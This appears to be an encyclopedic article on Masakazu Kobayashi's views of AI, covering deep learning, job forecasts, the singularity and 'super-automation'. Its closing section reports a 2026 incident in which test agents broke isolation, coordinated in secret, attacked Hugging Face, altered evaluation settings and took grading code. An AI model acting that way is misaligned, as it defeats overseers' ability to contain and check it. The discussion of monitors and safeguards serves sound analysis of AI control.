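# Masakazu Kobayashi on the impact of AI and whether it threatens humanity

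## Who Masakazu Kobayashi is and how he explains deep learning

Masakazu Kobayashi (小林雅一, born 1963) is a Japanese journalist and technology researcher who explains artificial intelligence to general readers. Two of his books ask whether AI endangers people: *AIの衝撃: 人工知能は人類の敵か* ("The impact of AI: is artificial intelligence humanity's enemy?", 2015) and *AIが人間を殺す日* ("The day AI kills people", 2017). Both belong to a debate known in Japan as AI脅威論 (the "AI threat argument"), a label for claims that AI endangers jobs, society or human survival. Kobayashi thinks hostile superintelligence is a remote worry, and fears instead that people will hand control of dangerous machines to software that nobody can inspect. That fear rests on his account of how the software works, especially deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks that find patterns in data without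 hand-written rules.

### Career and books

Kobayashi studied science at the University of Tokyo and took a master's degree there. A contributor's note in *人工知能の近未来* (2015), part of a series from the Tokyo policy institute NIRA (National Institute for Research Advancement), describes his later career. He worked at the electronics maker Toshiba, the business and technology publisher Nikkei BP and Yomiuri America, and taught part-time at Keio University's institute for media and communications research. In 2006 he joined the research institute of KDDI, one of Japan's large telephone companies. In 2015 he was a research fellow there and a visiting associate professor at a graduate school of information security. At KDDI he studied and reported on advanced science and the IT industry, so he writes about AI as a scientifically trained observer, not as someone who builds it.

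NIRA credits Kobayashi with a reputation for foresight. Contributors' notes often include such praise, but the dates of his books give it some support. His *クラウドからAIへ* ("From the cloud to AI") came out in the Asahi Shinsho paperback series in 2013. In its title and subtitle, he forecast that Apple, Google and Facebook, which were then competing over services run from remote data centres, would next compete mainly over AI. Two years later he complained that Japanese universities and companies had missed deep learning when it appeared in 2006 and were only then hurrying to catch up, which would make a popular paperback on AI in 2013 early for Japan.

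Kodansha published *AIの衝撃* (2015) in March 2015, as number 2307 in its Gendai Shinsho series. Its subtitle is a direct question about whether AI threatens humanity. The closest dated statement of Kobayashi's views at the time is a half-page interview from May or June 2015 in NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an English edition. The interview shows that his attention was mostly on industry, though it doesn't summarize the book. He expected AI to make existing products intelligent and so revive stagnant industries. Robot vacuum cleaners, smart televisions and phone assistants had come first, and he expected self-driving cars, drones and nursing robots to follow.

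Kobayashi was critical of Japan's response. He thought new AI institutes set up for appearance's sake would waste taxpayers' money, and that individual researchers with broad vision mattered more than big budgets. Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo whom NIRA interviewed for the same issue, was more hopeful. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years with a new generation of engineers trained in deep learning. Kobayashi mentions danger only at the end of his statement, where he warns of missiles that choose their own targets.

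His 2017 book, *AIが人間を殺す日* (Shueisha), reversed those proportions. It has chapters on the AI threat argument, self-driving cars, medicine, weapons and "super-automation", his term for automation in which a machine controls itself as well as supplying power or doing routine work. 文 (2018), a master's student at Jeju National University, translated the introduction, the first chapter and part of the second into Korean as *AI가 인간을 해치는 날*, softening "kills" in the title to "harms". That translation contains Kobayashi's fullest explanation of the technology outside Japanese. Kobayashi has since written a book (2023) on generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code.

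### Three kinds of AI in one car

Kobayashi explains AI through the example of a self-driving car. In 文's translation, he says the car uses three techniques, each from a different period of AI research and with a different function.

Rule-based AI is the oldest kind. An engineer writes instructions of the form "if this happens, do that" in a programming language. Kobayashi's examples are the traffic rules to stop at a red light, keep to the left in Japan, and give way to oncoming traffic when turning right. He notes that when people can state the right behaviour exactly, writing it down is still easier than having a machine learn it.

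Statistical AI spread from the 1990s, and Kobayashi's example of it is the hidden Markov model. The car uses it to work out where nearby cars and pedestrians are. Their true positions are "hidden", because the car has only sensor readings and every reading contains some error. "Markov" means that the estimate for this moment depends on the state just before it and not on the whole past. The software first predicts where the pedestrian should be now, given the last estimate, and then corrects the prediction with a new reading by means of Bayes' theorem:

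P(position | reading) = P(reading | position) × P(position) ÷ P(reading)

Kobayashi leaves out the arithmetic, but a short example shows how it works. Suppose the last estimate gave an 80% chance that a pedestrian was on the kerb and a 20% chance that she was in the road, and that in each interval there is a 10% chance that she moves from one to the other. The predicted chance that she is in the road is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. A sensor then places her in the road. If it does this for 90% of people who are in the road and, wrongly, for 20% of people on the kerb, the weights are 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234 for the road and 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 for the kerb. The chance that she is in the road rises to 0.234 ÷ (0.234 + 0.148), or about 61%. A second such reading one interval later raises it to about 87%. The estimate combines successive readings, so it doesn't depend on any single one, and engineers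 don't have to write a rule for the situation.

The car uses neural networks to recognise whether something moving ahead is a pedestrian, a dog or a plastic bag. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a function whose graph is not a straight line. The network takes in pixels and produces scores for "pedestrian", "dog" and "bag". During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the right answers, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After many examples, the early layers usually respond to edges and the later ones to shapes and whole objects. A trained network can use the dots in a picture to recognise a cat, whereas, according to gihyo.jp's Japanese primer *さまざまな要因が組み合わさって進化したAI*,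 an ordinary program handles a file called cat.JPG only as a collection of dots with the name "cat".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks now standard for images, instead divides AI into only two categories, "good old-fashioned AI" and the machine learning that came after it, according to *ヤン・ルカン，AIを語る* (2022), a review of his memoir in a Japanese computing journal. Kobayashi's scheme is compatible with this, since he classes both hidden Markov models and neural networks as machine learning. He separates them because he wants to show what happens when one vehicle combines techniques built on different principles.

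His example is a self-driving car at roadworks. Workers have set out cones to make a temporary lane round a hole, and the lane crosses the centre line. The traffic light ahead is red, but a man with a flag is waving cars through. A human driver follows the flag without much thought. The car's statistical software processes the sensor data and finds that the lane between the cones is the only way past. But the programmed rules forbid crossing the centre line or passing a red light, and no part of the system can interpret the flag. The car stops driving itself because its learned judgement contradicts its programmed rules.

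Kobayashi also gives the example of a car crashing just ahead, where the safe move may be to swerve into the opposite lane or even onto the pavement. An engineer could write an exception for each of these cases, but he argues that the list would never be complete, because nobody can foresee everything that may happen on a public road.

The example does not fit Kobayashi's scheme exactly. He assigns spotting cones to the neural network, while the hidden Markov model only tracks where things are. Choosing a path between the cones is planning, which he does not list as a separate task. The conflict is still real, and it would arise whichever component proposed the path. The car lacks a way to decide when to set a rule aside, and better recognition alone would not provide one.

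### How far the brain explains deep learning

Kobayashi gives a biological explanation of why deep learning works. He says the method applies theories from research on the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes sight, and so suits images best. Because the brain's perceptual regions are versatile, he continues, a design taken from vision also works for hearing, and hence for speech. He groups image and speech recognition under pattern recognition, the identification of images, sounds or regularities in data, and in 2017 he judged it the only field in which AI had surpassed people. His forecast of which jobs would go depends on that judgement. In the NIRA interview, he had said that AI came out of its long "AI winter" from 2006 because researchers began applying the results of brain science in earnest.

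This is partly right. Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular places and angles. Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, based a layered network on this finding in 1980. LeCun's convolutional networks have a similar structure. They scan an image for small local features and combine them into larger ones.

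But those dates are a problem for Kobayashi's explanation, because the findings about the visual cortex were more than forty years old by 2006 and cannot explain why the field revived when it did. Computing power and data fit the timing better. According to gihyo.jp, cloud computing made large clusters of computers widely available, the extra power let research on deep learning advance in the 2010s, and a boom in AI research followed. Reiko Kanda of NIRA, introducing the issue in which Kobayashi appears, names the internet and faster processors alongside brain science.

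Deep learning also works only loosely like the brain. Brain cells fire in pulses over time, while the units of an ordinary network add up weighted numbers. Nobody has shown that the brain corrects itself by sending errors backwards through its layers, as the training algorithm does. Some specialists also credit areas of neuroscience other than vision. The neuroscientists Nagao and Honda, in the special issue *人工知能と神経科学*, trace a large influence on deep learning to a theory of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

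Noriko Arai, the mathematician who led a project to get an AI through the University of Tokyo's entrance examination, explained deep learning without reference to the brain. In the same issue as Kobayashi, she compared it to principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many measurements into the few combinations that vary most. Unlike Kobayashi's comparison, hers shows that a network compresses regularities in data and need not resemble a brain to do so. But it understates what deep learning can do. Principal component analysis can only form weighted sums, while a network also applies a nonlinear function to its sums at every layer and can therefore represent far more complicated patterns. The comparison is thus too weak to support Arai's inference that deep learning would never arrive at meaning.

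Generative AI is the hardest kind of AI to explain by comparing deep learning to the visual cortex. The same basic method of layers, weights and training on errors now produces prose and working code. A reader who thought of deep learning as an artificial visual system that could also process sound would have had no reason to expect this.

### AlphaGo

Kobayashi's main example is AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie, by three games to none, in May 2017. In 文's translation, Kobayashi explains the victories as pattern recognition. AlphaGo had learned from a huge number of human games, and from games against itself, which arrangements of black and white stones favour which side. During play, it picked the move that would make the arrangement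 a little more favourable. He guesses that human professionals make snap judgements in much the same way.

Kobayashi describes AlphaGo's neural networks but leaves out its search, although both appear in the title of DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One network proposed plausible moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search then used both to look ahead. It followed a promising move, a likely reply, an answer to that reply and so on, scored the position it reached, and carried that score back to the first move. After many thousands of such sequences, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most often.

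DeepMind later measured how much the search contributed. In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, the full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That is very strong play, and Kobayashi was right to be impressed by what recognition could do unaided, but it is well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. The victory he offers as proof of superhuman pattern recognition combined recognition with planning, which suggests that he underestimated what AI could do even in 2017.

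### The black box

Kobayashi's most serious criticism of deep learning is that it is a black box, meaning that neither its users nor its makers can tell why it gives a particular answer, even when they can check the answer itself. He has in mind cases like Deep Patient, a hospital system that predicted illnesses well but did not explain its predictions.

A network's answers are hard to explain even for the engineers who trained it, although they can print out every weight. There may be millions of weights, each affects many answers, and no single one corresponds to a reason such as "the patient's blood sugar is rising". With rule-based AI, an engineer can point to the line of code that stopped the car. In a hidden Markov model, the probabilities at least refer to named things, such as a pedestrian and a kerb. AlphaGo falls in between, since its makers could see which lines of play it had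 examined but not why the network rated one position above another.

Kobayashi acknowledges that people have always trusted their lives to machines they do not understand. Few passengers could explain how a jet airliner or a high-speed train works. He argues that society accepted such machines because the scientists and engineers behind them understood them and could find the cause when something failed. Deep learning removes that safeguard, since the experts may not understand the system either. He knew of research into "explainable AI", which aims to show why such systems produce the results they do, but in 2017 he thought it had barely begun.

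## Which jobs he expected AI to take

Kobayashi expected AI to threaten only a few occupations, some of them very well paid, and thought most workers would be safe for decades. He reasoned that a job was in danger to the extent that it consisted of pattern recognition, because that was the only thing AI did better than people. In 2017 the best-known part of the AI threat argument was a forecast that machines could take about half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, which Kobayashi thought was far too high.

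### The forecasts he was answering

The figure of one half goes back to *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. *AI and Employment*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, ranks it as the most famous study of its kind. Frey and Osborne asked machine learning specialists whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on the answers and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

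In 2015 the Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, worked with Osborne on a similar study of Japan and arrived at 49%. In April 2016 Japan's economy ministry issued its own forecast, which Kaneo Inoue recounts in *AI時代を見据えたキャリア教育の考察*. The ministry expected the country to lose 7.35 million jobs by 2030 if it did nothing, but 1.61 million if it reformed its regulations and schooling and its companies cooperated across industries. Besides machines replacing Japanese workers, the ministry feared that foreign companies would use AI to control the core of each business, reduce Japanese firms to subcontractors and draw well-paid work abroad.

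In 文's Korean translation, Kobayashi says the Oxford and Nomura researchers expected about half of the 600 to 700 occupations they listed to disappear. Both teams actually counted workers rather than occupations, and they estimated what machines could technically do, not what employers would do with them. Isamu Yamamoto (2019), an economist at Keio University, makes the second point in *AIと雇用（下）*. He also objects that the Oxford method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. When researchers at the OECD used data on individual workers' tasks, the share at risk fell to around 10%. Tanabe (2019), in *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか*, gives 9% for the United States. Yamamoto adds that the Oxford model learned from experts' subjective guesses, which limits its accuracy however refined the statistics are.

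### The pattern recognition test

Kobayashi's objection is less technical. He says he doesn't want to quibble with eminent researchers, but then makes fun of their lists of doomed jobs, which include barbers, carpenters and fashion models. He argues that robots would struggle to replace barbers and carpenters, who need delicate hands and have to communicate well. He thinks the case of models isn't even worth discussing, since nobody would want to wear clothes that a robot had worn.

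Some of the Oxford figures are odd. Frey and Osborne gave barbers an 80% chance of automation and hairdressers 11%, although the two do much the same work. But their model did account for the abilities Kobayashi has in mind, with measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill. Osborne, as Kaneo Inoue notes, names creativity and social intelligence as the hardest abilities to automate. Kobayashi and the Oxford researchers therefore largely agree on which abilities are hard to automate, but disagree about how much ordinary jobs require them.

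Kobayashi expected AI to take jobs that depend heavily on pattern recognition. A fund manager, for example, reads economic indicators, central banks' moves and market sentiment for signs that a share will rise. A loan officer looks through card payments, existing mortgages and everyday spending for signs that a borrower will default. A radiologist searches MRI and CT scans for tumours. He also expected self-driving vehicles to replace taxi and truck drivers.

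He argued that most other work also draws on insight, observation, communication, empathy and sensitivity, which people use without noticing, even in jobs they call monotonous. He thought AI would need several decades or longer to acquire these abilities. He therefore concluded that job losses would be limited to the few fields built on pattern recognition. In other fields, he expected people and machines to gradually divide the work, each making up for what the other lacked.

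The inference from automated tasks to lost jobs is weak. A machine that takes over the largest task in a job doesn't necessarily abolish the job, as the OECD's much lower figure suggests. Kobayashi uses this point to argue that barbers will keep their jobs, but he doesn't apply it to radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and answer for mistakes.

He supports his view of manual work with the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency held in California in June 2015. He thinks it confirmed how hard it would be to build humanoid robots that could replace people on construction sites and in distribution centres, although the contest was designed around disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs, while human operators guided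 them over a poor communications link. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean institute KAIST, took almost 45 minutes to complete eight tasks, and many of the other robots fell over.

This was good evidence that robot legs and hands were far behind human ones. It is less relevant to distribution centres, where the work can be rearranged to suit simpler machines. Amazon already had about 30,000 wheeled robots in its warehouses that year, carrying shelves to human packers.

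Kobayashi also thought that if capable robots did arrive, they would mostly fill vacancies in services, construction and distribution. Japan's shrinking labour force gives this view some support. Kaneo Inoue cites a forecast that the labour force would fall by nearly 10 million within about 15 years, more than the 7.35 million jobs lost in the ministry's worst case. But the people who lose jobs may not be able to do the vacant ones. Tanabe quotes a 2018 projection by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that Japan in 2030 will have a surplus of factory and office workers and a shortage of 1.7 million professionals.

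### The BlackRock figures

Kobayashi's one example of a company already replacing people is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. He writes that in March 2017 it announced it would cut its fund managers from 53 to 17 or fewer as it moved to algorithmic trading and AI, which cost less and performed well. He cites a *New York Times* report by Landon Thomas Jr. from 28 March 2017.

The report does not support that cut. Thomas wrote that seven of BlackRock's 53 stock portfolio managers were expected to step down from their funds, though some would stay on as advisers. He also wrote that at least 36 employees connected with the funds were leaving. Kobayashi seems to have subtracted those 36 employees from the 53 managers to get his "17 or fewer". Subtracting the seven managers instead leaves 46 running funds, a cut of about 13% rather than two-thirds.

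BlackRock made the cut because customers were leaving its expensive, hand-picked funds for cheap ones that track an index. An index fund buys whatever is in the index, so it involves no pattern recognition. These funds threatened fund managers' jobs at least as much as machines that could pick investments better.

### After ChatGPT

Kobayashi returned to the subject in 2020 with *仕事の未来* ("The future of work"). Its subtitle mentions both "the trap of job automation" and "the reality of the gig economy", in which people take single tasks through an app. Including the gig economy suggests a danger that his earlier test leaves out, which is that software can make a job worse without taking it, by assigning the work, setting the pay and rating the worker.

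Two books on generative AI followed in 2023. In the subtitle of *生成AI*, which Diamond published in July, Kobayashi asks how the technology behind ChatGPT will change business and shake human creativity. In 2017 he had expected human sensitivity to be out of AI's reach for decades, but by 2023 machines could write and draw. The publisher's summary traces this development to a single paper published in 2017, the year of his forecast. The paper is evidently Google's *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the network design behind ChatGPT.

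Wani Books published his second book of that year, *AIと共に働く* ("Working with AI"), in October. It covers AI's uses, pitfalls and limits. According to the publisher's description, anyone hiring an assistant would struggle to find a better candidate than ChatGPT. In 2017 he had predicted a similar division of labour for most jobs, but he had not expected the assistant to draft, summarise and translate, as it now does.

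A language model learns regularities in text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so its writing could also be called pattern recognition. That would preserve Kobayashi's test, but contracts, news reports and computer programs would then all count as patterns, and the test would no longer separate a few exposed occupations from the rest.

The economist Tomohiro Inoue has long held the opposite view. Writing in *アド・スタディーズ* in 2025, he argues that AI, unlike the steam engine, becomes more like a person as it advances. He therefore rejects the reassurance many economists find in the Industrial Revolution, when machines caused only local and temporary unemployment. In his slides *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, he recalls his 2016 forecast that general-purpose AI, able to do most of what an average worker can do on a computer, would appear around 2030 and cause serious unemployment. By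 late 2026 AI agents could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so his date for AI's abilities looks much better than Kobayashi's "decades", though this doesn't settle whether mass unemployment will follow.

### What has happened to the jobs

Radiologists are the clearest test of Kobayashi's list because software for reading scans has been on sale for years. So far, radiologists have done well. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' pay had risen sharply since 2015. She also cited a study of three hospitals that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

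If AI halved the 36% of their time that radiologists spend on images, their total work would fall by 18%. A hospital could then employ 18% fewer radiologists, or keep them all and handle about 22% more patients. Demand for scans has been growing, so hospitals have had reason to keep their radiologists.

In 2017, Kobayashi expected fully self-driving cars not long after 2020. His forecast for drivers has come true more slowly than that, and unevenly, though their jobs are still at risk. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. In Japan, the telephone company KDDI, whose research institute he joined in 2006, is now an investor in driverless taxis. KDDI (2026) announced in November that it and the start-up newmo aim to open a commercial service in Sakai, near Osaka, in 2028.

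Fashion models have turned out to be vulnerable to AI, though Kobayashi thought replacing them was out of the question. In 2025 the clothing chain H&M began making digital copies of 30 models for its advertising, and *Vogue* ran a Guess advertisement featuring an AI-generated woman. Kobayashi had pictured a robot wearing the clothes, but a company that needs only a photograph can use a generated image.

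Office work is the largest gap in his forecast. In *生成ＡＩが描く日本の職業の明暗とその対応策*, a study for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Nitta (2024) sorted Japanese occupations by how generative AI would affect them. About 20% of workers were in jobs it could replace, and about another 20% were in jobs it would assist. Workers in the replaceable group earned slightly less than average, while those in the assisted group earned more. Finance had many workers in both groups, which partly supports Kobayashi's worry about loan officers.

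Like the Oxford figure, these are estimates of what could happen. Adoption in Japan began slowly. Iwatsuki (2026) reports in *日本における生成AIの導入後の従業員への影響* that 10.6% of Japanese workers were at firms using generative AI in May and June 2024. Their uses included drafting and editing documents, translating, writing and correcting code, and developing ideas. Kobayashi's 2017 test would not have marked any of these tasks as exposed.

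The heads of AI companies have made far bolder predictions. In *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Newport recalls that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicting human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Newport notes that some of these leaders have since begun to back away from such predictions. Because they sell AI, neither their predictions nor their retreat from them is worth much as evidence.

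Payroll records are better evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers had not fallen in the same way. One plausible explanation is that AI first replaces the routine work companies give to beginners, while experienced staff still decide what to build and check the results.

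AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. But if AI caused a good part of the fall, Kobayashi was right to defend barbers and carpenters but overlooked one of the first groups of workers to lose out.

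## Whether AI is humanity's enemy: the singularity and the loss of human control

In 2017 Kobayashi did not think AI was humanity's enemy. Later events support his concern about people giving up control of machines, but make that danger harder to separate from superintelligence than he supposed.

Kobayashi first asked whether AI is humanity's enemy in the subtitle of *AIの衝撃* (2015). He barely discussed the question in his NIRA interview that year. His fuller answer in *AIが人間を殺す日* relies on later events, including AlphaGo's victories and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, so it doesn't show what he concluded in the earlier book. According to their publishers, his two 2023 books on generative AI are about business, creativity and work.

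### The 2045 problem

The date comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence around 2045. He called this the singularity, and in Japan it is also known as the "2045 problem". Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and all human brains together about 10²⁶. Extrapolating from the fall in computer prices, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases would supply 10³⁵ calculations a second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

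This forecast is about hardware, and it doesn't show what software would run on it or what goals that software would pursue. In 文's translation, Kobayashi describes an expanded version of the story in which AI acquires consciousness and emotions, comes to rule people and finally threatens their survival, and he adds that Kurzweil did not originally say all this. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and looked forward to it.

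Fear of AI was common in Japan by the time Kobayashi wrote. *AIをどう見るか*, a NIRA paper by Kumon and Hagi (2016), discussed both high hopes for deep learning and anxiety about machines far more intelligent than people. Kobayashi thought two celebrities, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, had made this anxiety respectable. He objected that neither was an AI specialist or likely to know in detail how the technology worked, and he suspected them of wanting attention.

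Kobayashi prefers the opinion of Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher at Stanford, who compared worrying that AI will destroy humanity to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars one day, Kobayashi explains, but filling the planet would take centuries more. He says nobody can rule out the singularity, but that it would take even longer than the decades he allows for AI to acquire empathy and insight.

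His appeal to expertise was weak even in 2017. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, also co-wrote one of Hawking's best-known warnings, an article in the *Independent* in May 2014. Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 until early 2017, so he had a commercial interest in the technology as well as knowledge of it.

The Mars comparison is also weak because nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, while several rich companies were trying to build machines that could match people at everything. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell used the comparison to make the opposite point, writing that the world was in effect preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe on arrival.

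### Warnings from deep learning's pioneers

Kobayashi's objection to Hawking and Musk has lost most of its force since 2023, because some of the inventors of deep learning now give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for this work with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, an estimate close to Kobayashi's.

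Later that month Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians soon repeated it. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, notes one example in a speech to the European Parliament.

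Experts still disagree. LeCun and Ng dismiss the danger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers they approached replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a reader who follows the specialists, as Kobayashi advised, can no longer dismiss the fear as a fantasy of outsiders.

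Kobayashi was answering a story about machines that become conscious and turn on their makers, but researchers such as Russell now worry about a capable system with a badly chosen goal. Such a system might resist correction even if it weren't conscious, because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) overstates the claims of two works from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by taking them to assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. *AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, and people keep control in one of them. The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies only if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. But neither work depends on a machine that hates people, which is the idea Kobayashi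 found easiest to dismiss.

### Super-automation

Having set aside the singularity, Kobayashi offers what he calls the true threat of AI. He presents it as the last stage in a history of automation that began with the steam engine, and his argument has five steps:

1. The first three industrial revolutions automated power and routine work, but people kept control. The steam engine drove the locomotive, the petrol engine drove the car and the industrial robot repeated movements that workers had programmed, while a person still decided where the machine went or what it did.
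2. AI is now taking over control as well, which Kobayashi calls humanity's last stronghold.
3. The people who build these systems may not understand how they reach their decisions.
4. If such a machine malfunctions or runs out of control, people may therefore be unable to correct it, and the damage could be catastrophic.
5. Researchers and the public must decide now how much control people should keep.

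He calls the change in the second step "super-automation". He uses the term interchangeably with "human out of the loop", meaning that the machine decides and acts without a person. His example is a prototype car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, which Google showed in California in 2015. If it went out of control on a motorway, he writes, the person inside could only wait for it to hit something. The opposite is "human in the loop", where a person makes the final decision or can override the machine.

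The language of loops predates Kobayashi. Perkowitz (2016) used it a year earlier in the title of a book review, *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, and Human Rights Watch used it in 2012 in *Losing Humanity*, a report on autonomous weapons. That report distinguished a human "in the loop", whose command the machine needs before it can act, from a human "on the loop", who watches the machine and can step in. Kobayashi calls both "in the loop", and so overlooks an important difference. A person who must approve every action will at least know about it, but a supervisor has to notice a problem in time to stop it.

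### Automatic control before AI

The history in Kobayashi's first step is wrong, and his own leading example shows why. In 1788 James Watt fitted the steam engine with a governor, a pair of metal balls that spun with the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a lever partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, they fell and the valve opened. In simplified form:

valve opening = normal opening − k × (speed − target speed)

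Suppose the target is 60 turns a minute and k is 2 percentage points per turn. If the load drops and the engine speeds up to 65, the governor closes the valve by 10 percentage points without anyone touching it. Thermostats control heating in a similar way. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past judges near Paris with his hands in the air while a gyroscopic autopilot kept the aircraft level. Kobe's Port Liner has carried passengers in driverless trains since 1981.

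But these machines do less than Kobayashi had in mind. A governor keeps one quantity near a target that a person has chosen, and the Port Liner runs on its own track, where no child can chase a ball in front of it. Engineers can also analyse them. If k is too large, a governor overcorrects and the engine alternately speeds up and slows down. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such disturbances die away. Nobody can do a similar analysis for a deep learning system that has to handle everything on a public road.

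Machines have controlled other machines since the 18th century, so the change Kobayashi noticed is narrower than he described. AI can take over judgement in open surroundings, using rules it learned rather than rules people wrote. His argument therefore depends mostly on its third and fourth steps.

### Whether people could correct a failure

Satoshi Kurihara (栗原), an AI researcher at Keio University, doubts that deep learning systems, though black boxes, are as different as they seem from the machines that society trusted in the past. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, written around 2021 for a journal of Japan's communications ministry, he finds it odd to treat readability and controllability as problems peculiar to AI. He points out that the code of a computer's operating system is now too long and complex for any one engineer to understand all of it.

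That is true, but an engineer can still read whichever part of the operating system fails, and somebody wrote that part for a reason. Most weights in a neural network have no such separate meaning. Kobayashi's concern therefore still holds, though he exaggerates how well past experts understood their creations.

Kurihara warns that even programs people understand can go wrong, and gives automated share trading as an example. Some programs sell when words such as "disaster" or "terrorism" fill social media. Their sales push the price down, which triggers other programs designed to sell after a sharp fall. The price then falls further and triggers still more programs. Each program follows its instructions correctly, yet together they cause a crash that none of their designers planned. Kurihara fears that armed drones working in groups could fail in a similar way.

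The American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows what correcting such a failure can involve. The Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points and regained most of them in just over half an hour. According to the official inquiry, prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

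People could not follow the crash as it happened, but it could still be corrected. A safeguard can stop a machine even if no one can explain what the machine is doing, so Kobayashi's fourth step does not follow from his third alone. It would also require, for example, that the machine acts too fast for the safeguard, has no safeguard (like the Google car), or can interfere with it.

The crash also raises a problem for Kobayashi's remedy of keeping a human in the loop, because no person could have reacted as quickly as the exchange's computer did. Kurihara concludes that the only realistic way to monitor AI is with other AI, and he regrets that people will have less and less room to intervene. If he is right, a human in the loop will often be too slow to help. But the monitoring AI would also be hard to check, since it may be a black box too.

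### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

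This was a loss of control in Kobayashi's sense, since the agents acted without human involvement. But he had imagined machines that break down, like a car running out of control, whereas these agents worked well and pursued something their makers had not asked for. They also changed the evaluation settings, which help people check them. Kurihara's warning about groups also applies, because isolating each agent was supposed to keep all of them contained.

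None of this required consciousness or hostility. *手塚治虫はAIの危機を描いていた！* (KIJIKUL, 2026), a popular Japanese article from October on AI and the comics of Osamu Tezuka, cautions against treating every such case as a rebellion. It advises readers to look first for details such as faults in the test environment, misunderstandings about what the AI had permission to do, and attempts to complete its assigned task. Incidents with these causes can still harm the owner of the computers.

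The damage was also limited, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. Still, the break-in shows that a serious, temporary loss of control is no longer a distant prospect, and that it can come from the kind of goal-seeking that worries researchers like Russell, though it doesn't prove that AI will escape human control for good. Kobayashi was right to expect loss of control to come from machines much simpler than a superintelligence, but he didn't foresee that studying such failures would become part of the debate about superintelligence.

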